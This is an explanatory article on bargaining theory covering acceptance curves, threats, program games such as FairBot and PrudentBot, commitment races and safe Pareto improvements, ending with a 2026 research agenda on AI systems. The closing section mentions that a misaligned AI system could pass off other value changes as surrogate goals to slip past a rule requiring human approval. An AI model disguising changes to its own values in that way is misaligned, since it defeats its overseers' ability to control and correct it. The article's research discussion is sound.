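These refusals discourage the other side from misrepresenting its value, as the blocked trades did for Myerson's mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies, because it covers agents who refuse at random. A well-chosen acceptance curve can at most bring the agents closer to the best feasible result, and they need to know the probability of each possible value to choose it.

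### A salary review

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its author's attempt to use the idea at work. The author, who ran the risk analytics team at a financial technology company, wanted an accurate rating at the annual review and told the boss in advance the probability of staying after each possible result.

| Result of the review | Chance of staying |
|---|---|
| Highest rating | 100% |
| Average rating | 90% |
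| Below average | 70% |
| Performance improvement plan | 50% |

The rating turned out to be average. The author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

This anecdote shows that one manager could hear such a statement without taking offence, but not that it improved the rating, since nobody knows what the manager would have done without it. The numbers also don't follow from F/x, because the author did not say what each rating was worth to the company or which one was fair. An employee who rolled badly would have had to give up a job they preferred to keep.

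The boss didn't see the roll either. The author kept it private because a low number would have revealed the coming job search too early. A responder who can hide the roll can also ignore it, or claim that it supported whatever they wanted to do. A suspicious boss might therefore treat "90 per cent" as 100.

The author had offered a cryptographic remedy, which the boss thought unnecessary. In a simple version, the employee chooses a secret number and publishes a hash of it, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the number but would expose any later change. After the review, the boss names another number, the employee reveals the secret one, and the two together determine the roll, so neither can control the result. However, this proves only what the roll was, and the employee can still decide to stay when the result is "leave".

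One commenter thought the approach worked because the company was used to quantitative risk. At other companies, colleagues might see the employee as someone who plays tricks after failing to get his way, and he could lose their trust permanently. That loss of trust would be hard to include in the acceptance curve.

### Refusing and threatening

Some defenders of the rule also apply it to threats. Suppose two drivers are playing Chicken. If one dares and the other yields, they get 5 and −1. If both dare, they get −100 each, and if both yield, they get 0. A fair arrangement might be to toss a coin to decide who yields, which is worth 2 to each. Now one driver announces that he will dare whatever happens. His fallback is −100, so by the same formula the other driver can yield with a probability of up to

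(2 + 100)/(5 + 100),

or about 97 per cent. The aggressive driver then expects no more than the 2 he could have had from the coin toss. The other driver expects about −3.8, which is worse than always yielding but far better than a certain crash.

The small chance of refusal is enough only because a crash is so bad for the driver who made the threat. Suppose instead that a blackmailer would gain 5 if the victim paid, lose 1 by carrying out the threat, and get 0 by leaving the victim alone. The victim can then pay at most one time in six without making the threat profitable. If the victim knows nothing about the blackmailer's payoffs, any chance of paying could make the threat profitable.

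*Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* raises a doubt about probabilistic threats. A voter who tells a candidate "meet my demands or I'll vote for your opponent with probability 1/3" seems to make a weaker threat than one who promises to do it for certain. The essay compares this to speaking for a group a third of the size. Refusing $4 one time in six costs the proposer only $1 on average, but this cancels the $1 gained by keeping $6 instead of $5, so a proposer who knows the odds needs no stronger deterrent. A candidate may have to give up much more than a third of a vote to meet the voter's demands, so the weaker threat may not be enough.

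Many of the rule's defenders also hold that rational agents should ignore threats. If refusing an unfair offer is a threat, the proposer should apparently ignore the acceptance curve. Forum members were still debating this in July 2026, when a comment in the thread "Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?" linked to *Probabilistic Negotiation*.

On one definition from game theory, Alice threatens Bob if she says she will respond to some action of his in a way that harms them both. Refusing $4 costs the responder $4 and the proposer $6, so announcing the curve counts as a threat. But telling a shop that you won't buy a coat at its current price also counts as one, if you would rather pay that price than go without.

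Another way to tell a threat from a warning is to ask what the agent would do if the other side could not react. A company that has found a cheaper supplier, and will switch unless its present supplier lowers its price, is giving a warning when it says so. If the company would rather not switch and only wants a discount, it is making a threat. A bank that says it will repossess a house to recover its money is also giving a warning, because it would do so even if this had no effect on other borrowers. By this test the curve is again a threat, because a responder who could not influence the offer would take the $4.

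Some defenders use the word "threat" only for attempts to get more than a fair share. By that standard the curve is not a threat, since the proposer can always get $5 by offering $5. But a proposer who sincerely thinks it deserves $6 will see the curve as pressure to accept less than its fair share. The definition works only for agents who already agree about what is fair, and those agents have little need for the curve.

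One can also compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agents had never met. A responder who refuses only withholds a benefit, because the proposer gets nothing, just as they would have without the responder. Bob imposes a harm when he sounds an alarm next to Alice's house, because she ends up $200 worse off than if he didn't exist. Agents can use this comparison to clearly distinguish refusals from threats without agreeing on a fair split. But a responder who unreasonably rejects anything below $9 is also only withholding a benefit, so an agent still needs some idea of fairness to decide which refusals to resist.

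Sometimes rejecting an unfair offer would deter nobody. Yudkowsky remarks in his entry that a farmer should not turn down a field's harvest because the field gives an "unfair" amount of grain. If an experimenter forbids offers above $2, the responder should accept $2, because the proposer had no choice. But this gives proposers a reason to seem to have no choice. For example, a company can send an employee who has no authority to change the price. The customer should then disregard the employee's lack of choice and respond to the company that set the price, but first has to find out whether the company set it that way to influence customers.

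Calling the curve a threat does not protect either side from losing money when they disagree, and under the most lenient curve the responder bears almost all of the loss. A proposer who proposes to keep $8 and ignores the curve on principle expects just under $5, while the responder expects $1.25.

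## Agents that can verify each other's commitments, 2014 to 2026

An acceptance curve deters a proposer only if the proposer believes the responder will follow it. If both agents are computer programs that can read each other's code, neither has to rely on the other's claims about what it will do. Game theorists study this situation as a program game. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code as input, and the programs' outputs are the players' actions.

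Schelling wrote in 1956 that a bargainer must sometimes commit to a conditional choice. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), a 1971 book by Nigel Howard was the first to study such commitments in the prisoner's dilemma, but only one player at a time could make its action depend on the other's. If both players promise to do whatever the other does, their promises don't determine what happens. Programs can avoid this problem because they respond to each other's code, which exists before anyone acts.

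### Cooperation by proof

In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. When both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither can gain by submitting anything else, because the other's program would then defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and consider it too brittle, because two CliqueBots will defect against each other if their code differs even slightly. A program could instead run the other's code to see what it does, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

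Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do with each other, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code.

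Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. By the theorem, if one can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then P has a proof. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate, so P would be true. This argument relies only on the two programs' code, so it can itself be written as a proof. P therefore has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

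The result also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages and for versions that only check proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough. However, FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a sense in which one such program could be the best, but found several obstacles.

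### Choosing among efficient deals

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but bargaining problems have many. In the demand game, two players divide 100 and each either demands 60 or is modest. Suppose both submit the program "if our code matches, be modest; otherwise demand 60". Each gets 50, and a player who switched to another program would get at most 40. They could also both submit "if our code matches, player 1 demands 60 and player 2 is modest; otherwise demand 60". Player 2 then gets only 40, but still can't gain by switching. If one player submits the first program and the other submits the second, both demand 60 and get nothing.

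DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which sensible programs fail to coordinate. Two people, Alice and Bob, have AI assistants that must agree on one of three meeting times.

| Time | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

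Suppose Alice and Bob each think that the other's program will probably insist on its owner's favourite slot, but give way to a program that always insists. Each one's best response is to submit a program that always insists, so they both do, and they never meet.

### Commitment races

A program that responds to the other's code can be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo described how this could lead to a commitment race. Suppose two agents are dividing 100. If one works out what the other will do, it may discover that the other has already committed to demanding 60, and then it can do no better than accept 40. If it commits to demanding 60 before finding out, the other may have to accept 40 instead. Each agent can therefore gain by committing before it has thought carefully, though a hasty commitment is more likely to be a bad one.

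DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group.) If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both systems may lock in the demand before either learns of the clash, as Schelling's buyer and seller could by post. They could instead commit to demanding 60 per cent unless the other turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. But an agent may prefer a commitment without exceptions, because being known to back down after a clash gives the other a reason to make high demands.

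The forum post *Boomerang* proposes a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base this decision on what others decided earlier. In the example of the two AI systems, a long enough delay would let both discover the clash in time. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, and the delay helps only if both have agreed to it.

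### Conditional disclosure of private information

Agents that can inspect each other may also overcome some of the problems caused by private information. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, a buyer can only claim to value the good at a certain amount. An AI system might instead let the other side check the part of its code that determines its preferences.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied agents that can disclose private information on the condition that the other agent has made certain commitments. This condition is useful when the information could help an opponent. Suppose a state is strong because it has a secret weapon. If it shows the weapon to its rival, the rival may offer better terms, but may also learn how to defend against the weapon and decide to fight. The state could avoid this danger by revealing the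 weapon only to a rival whose program already commits it to accept a settlement based on the true odds of victory.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem, a result that describes which outcomes agents can sustain in equilibrium. It gives sufficient conditions for an ex post efficient outcome without a mediator. They also showed how to write programs that approximately implement these equilibria, so that no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching programs.

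Their result is compatible with the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that neither agent can check the other's value. In the best equilibrium of the sealed-offer game, a seller who valued an object at 0.3 and a buyer who valued it at 0.5 failed to trade. If each could verify the other's value, they could agree in advance to trade at the midpoint of their values, here 0.4. With values uniform on 0 to 1, this rule would capture all of the possible gain instead of 84 per cent. But many other ways of dividing the gain would be just as efficient, so the agents would still have to choose one.

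The method also requires information that an agent can reveal and others can verify. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that disclosing strategies or source code may be impractical and that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on a deal may still be able to agree to make failure less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), imagine two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each government appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. An army is an advantage whatever the other side does, so both representatives will send one. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The governments trust their representatives' judgment, but can't assign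 probabilities to what they will decide.

Even so, the governments can do better than leaving the matter to the representatives. Each tells its representative not to use an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The instruction is binding only if the other government gives the same one. The representatives now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should demand the desert in exactly the cases where they would have demanded it with armies, but a clash now leads to a harmless dispute instead of a war.

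This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer use two assumptions about the representatives to prove that a change is such an improvement. The first is that representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions doesn't affect their play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and utility scales. The second assumption is plausible if a representative's pay depends only on the instructions, but less so if the representative also cares about what is really at stake.

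Sometimes one player can make a safe improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 always gains by stealing some of the resource, so robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both robots down. If robot 1's owner commits robot 1 to not stealing, robot 2 no longer needs to guard the resource. Robot 2's owner then gets exactly one unit more than before, whichever projects the robots choose, so robot 2's reasons for choosing each project stay the same. If robot 1 also chooses its project as it would have without the commitment, its owner gains one or two units.

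DiGiovanni describes two further examples in the agenda. In simulated conflict, agents bargain as usual, but if talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The two equally strong states disputing $100 would each expect $30 from war, but $50 from a simulation that gives the winner the whole sum. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

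The other example is a surrogate goal, which an agent gives its successor to divert threats from what the agent really values. Suppose a blackmailer demands $10 from a factory owner and threatens to burn down her $100 warehouse, which would cost him $2. She pays half the time, so she expects to lose $55 and he expects to gain $4. She could instead build an AI system to handle such demands and make it care as much about a worthless stone as about the warehouse. If smashing the stone would cost the blackmailer only $1, he will threaten the stone, because his expected gain rises to $4.50. The owner's expected loss falls to $5, since she loses nothing of value when he carries out the threat.

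This works only if the system gives in to threats against the stone about as often as the owner gave in to threats against the warehouse. If the system paid only 40 per cent of the time, the blackmailer would expect $3.40 and might go back to threatening the warehouse.

### Why demands must not depend on the fallback

Suppose the players in the demand game agree that if both demand 60, each will get 40 instead of nothing. Before the agreement, each demanded 60 one time in five, so they clashed 4 per cent of the time, and each had an expected payoff of 48. If they keep making the same demands, the fallback raises each player's expected payoff by 1.6 (4 per cent of 40), to 49.6.

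But a player who knows about the fallback has a reason to demand more. If the other player demands 60, demanding 60 and being modest now both yield 40. If the other player is modest, demanding 60 yields 60 instead of 50. Demanding 60 is never worse and sometimes better, so both players do it and each gets 40. Although the fallback can only improve the outcome for any given pair of demands, each player ends up with 8 less than they would without it.

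Smaller fallbacks have the same effect, but weaker. If each player gets c after a clash, each demands 60 with probability 10/(50 − c) in the symmetric equilibrium.

| Fallback for each player | Each expects if demands don't change | Probability that each demands 60 if they adjust | Each expects if they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 20% | 48 |
| 20 | 48.8 | 33% | 46.7 |
| 30 | 49.2 | 50% | 45 |
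| 40 | 49.6 | 100% | 40 |

When players adjust their demands, a more generous fallback makes both worse off. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He expects agents to agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and suggests two ways to make this condition precise. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

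Suppose both players in the demand game submit programs that always demand 60, and that accept 40 after a clash if the other program does too. Each program demands 60 whether or not the other accepts the fallback, so participation independence holds. But if the players had known that there would be no fallback, they would have demanded 60 only one time in five, so foreknowledge independence fails. Participation independence alone therefore does not stop the fallback from lowering each player's expected payoff from 48 to 40. DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is needed.

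### Improvements that preserve the players' incentives

One way to prevent higher demands is to improve every outcome while keeping the players' incentives the same. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) illustrates this with two countries disputing part of a seaway. If one country sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both only announce claims, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war and get −10 each.

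The countries could instead play a token game. Each privately writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They promise beforehand to translate the result into real actions that give a country 0.6v + 2 where it would originally have got v. The payoffs of 5 and 0 become 5 and 2, shared control becomes 3.2 each, and war becomes −4 each. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table has −5.5 for war, but their formula gives −4.) Every outcome is at least as good as before, and because the same formula changes every payoff, the countries should write down what they would originally have done.

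They can achieve these payoffs because the original game left out some profitable arrangements. If one country takes the whole seaway and the other lets it, they get 8 and −1, a total of 7. A lottery that gives the whole seaway to the first country with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3 has expected payoffs of 5 and 2, respectively. Without a binding agreement, neither country could safely let the other take everything.

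This approach doesn't work for the demand game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, with two players, a token game of this kind can't help if two or more of the possible payoff pairs are already efficient. The 60–40 and 40–60 splits are both efficient, so player 1's payoffs of 60 and 40 must stay the same. The only formula mv + b that leaves both numbers unchanged also leaves 0 unchanged, so the players still get nothing after a clash.

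The players have more options if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They can then agree on a replacement for each bad outcome, and a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever at least one possible default outcome is inefficient. In the demand game, they could agree that each player gets 40, or even 50, whenever both would have demanded 60. But this works only if there is a fact about what each player would have done, and the agreement doesn't influence it. For example, a player might already have arranged to copy a public figure's strategy.

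Sauerberg and Oesterheld also asked how hard it is for a computer to determine whether such improvements exist. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. No known method solves an NP-complete or NP-hard problem this fast in every case.

| What the players can commit to | Difficulty of deciding whether a safe improvement exists |
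|---|---|
| Not using certain actions | NP-complete |
| A token game whose results can be lotteries | Polynomial time |
| A token game without lotteries | Polynomial time for any fixed number of players |
| Acting on revealed defaults, if only one player can reveal its default | NP-hard |
| Acting on revealed defaults, if all players can | Polynomial time |

Even checking whether a given promise not to use certain actions is a safe improvement is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already found that the corresponding search in their setting is NP-complete. These are worst-case results for large games. The demand game is small enough to analyse by hand, but two AI systems negotiating over thousands of possible actions might miss a safe improvement.

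The commitments that Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider have a practical advantage, because others can check afterwards whether the players kept them. A court could enforce a promise not to send a navy, but it would be much harder to verify that a representative cares about what it was instructed to care about.

### The guaranteed minimum

Programs that can read each other's code can work out what each would do by default. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use this in their "renegotiation programs", each of which contains a default program and a proposed improvement for each inefficient outcome. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, a renegotiation program runs its default. If both renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is inefficient and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

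In the meeting example, Alice's default is to demand slot 1 and Bob's is to demand slot 2. If both programs propose slot 3 as the replacement, Alice and Bob get 1 each instead of 0. But Alice might propose slot 1 and Bob slot 2, and they would have the same disagreement as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

To reduce the problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a list of acceptable outcomes. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance selects an efficient outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player loses nothing by using a list that helps guarantee both players a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome.

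Alice and Bob's efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them, so the minimum is 1 for each. In the demand game, the efficient outcomes range from 60–40 to 40–60, so the minimum is 40 for each. If players could divide the 100 in any way, the minimum would be 0, since giving the other player everything would also be efficient. The guarantee would then help only if a clash could leave someone with less than 0, as a war might.

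Suppose Alice's program would otherwise end up with no meeting. She adds to her list every outcome in which Bob gets exactly 1 and she gets between 1 and 3. Her addition matters only if Bob's list includes one of these outcomes, in which case both do better than with no meeting. The addition gives Bob no more than he could have had by accepting slot 1, so he shouldn't have a reason to bargain harder. If Bob makes the corresponding addition, both lists include (1, 1), and each gets at least 1.

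Alice's list has to depend on Bob's program. Suppose that against one version of his program, she would have got 2 and he 0.8. If she always added (1, 1), the rule might choose it, and she would get 1 instead of 2. Against this version, she should add only outcomes that give Bob 1 and herself at least 2.

She could also offer a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each of them. But if Bob would otherwise have accepted slot 1, he now has a reason to remove it from his list to get the coin toss, so Alice will not want to offer the toss if she thinks he is likely to accept slot 1. If Bob reasons the same way about slot 2, both insist on their favourite slot and get only the minimum.

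DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that one can't generally guarantee more than the minimum, even with many rounds of renegotiation that must each improve the outcome for both players. If each player expects the other to offer almost everything in the last round, each makes only tiny concessions while waiting, and they finish barely above the minimum. Both have chosen the best program given their beliefs, but their beliefs about each other are wrong.

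The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the players do better than they would have without renegotiation. In the demand game, players who both demand 60 because they can rely on the fallback get 40 each. This satisfies the guarantee but is less than the 48 each expected when there was no fallback.

### What the proof assumes about beliefs

DiGiovanni and colleagues allow for players who predict each other incorrectly. Such a player can still prefer the program with the longer list, as long as its beliefs meet two conditions, both of which rule out punishment.

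The first condition is that each player must expect the other's program, if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, to treat their own renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated the default program inside it. Without this condition, Alice might fear that Bob would see her willingness to renegotiate as weakness and insist on slot 2.

The second condition is that Alice must be certain that if Bob responds to the outcomes she adds to her list, he will only add some of the same outcomes to his own. The justification is that her additions give him no reason to remove anything. However, Lukas Finnveden pointed out a problem with the published algorithm, and DiGiovanni accepts this in the agenda. Alice's program offers the minimum to any program that uses this kind of renegotiation, however aggressively it does so. Bob will get at least 1 anyway, so he has little to lose by removing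 slot 1 from his list and holding out for slot 2. DiGiovanni thinks Alice could avoid this by making the offer only if Bob doesn't bargain harder, but he has yet to confirm that the formal argument still works.

The theorem also requires players to break ties in favour of longer lists, since Alice gains nothing by adding outcomes that she is sure Bob's list will leave out. The rule that chooses an outcome from the overlap must also never leave a player worse off when the players add outcomes that both like at least as much as the one it would otherwise have chosen. The players must agree on this rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to fight over it, since a player who dislikes a rule can compensate by changing their own list.

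Finally, the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the framework could still offer insights into less ideal cases, such as countries whose climate laws take effect only if other countries pass similar ones. They also expect that it could be extended to cases with private information using DiGiovanni and Clifton's earlier work.

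### Open problems in the 2026 agenda

The agenda lists several gaps in the argument that agents will choose safe Pareto improvements for themselves. One is that real agents may commit at different times, and an agent that moves first can announce its program to influence the other's choice. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument survives this, but says it needs a more careful check. Very capable agents might also respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment, not just the commitment itself.

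Another gap concerns the assumption that agents will not be punished for renegotiating. The argument for this assumption supposes that agents base their demands on detailed information about each other. But an agent may avoid using such details for fear of becoming easier to exploit, and instead follow a crude rule, such as demanding more from any agent that uses safe Pareto improvements. Agents that expected this rule could have good reason to refuse safe Pareto improvements.

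Agents also need to verify what each other's programs would have done in different circumstances. If Alice can't check that Bob would have demanded the same without her offer, she may suspect that he is taking advantage of it. Surrogate goals might make this easier, because Bob would only have to verify that Alice had changed her AI system's goals and delegated the bargaining to it. But the system may need to adopt the new goal before choosing its demands, so that it has something at stake when it chooses them. An owner who fixes the demands first, knowing that threats will soon be aimed at something worthless, may ask for too much.

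The selection problem is only partly solved. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result lets agents secure the minimum without agreeing on a particular improvement, but they may still disagree about how to share anything above it. Oesterheld has raised a related objection to his own work with Conitzer. A safe improvement makes everyone better off than under some default, but this doesn't explain why an agent should choose the improved version of that default instead of an entirely different strategy.

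DiGiovanni thinks capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but he worries that the systems or their developers might rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war left nobody to give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't contact any humans. The exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned system could try to pass off other changes as surrogate goals.

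The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test whether current AI models make such mistakes. It would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, misunderstand what counts as a safe Pareto improvement, or express too much confidence about questions that experts still dispute. The tests would begin with simple conversations and move on to more realistic negotiations between AI agents. DiGiovanni admits that clear failures may be rare and that results from current models may not apply to later ones. When he published the agenda in April 2026, he had found models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, but he called this evidence anecdotal.
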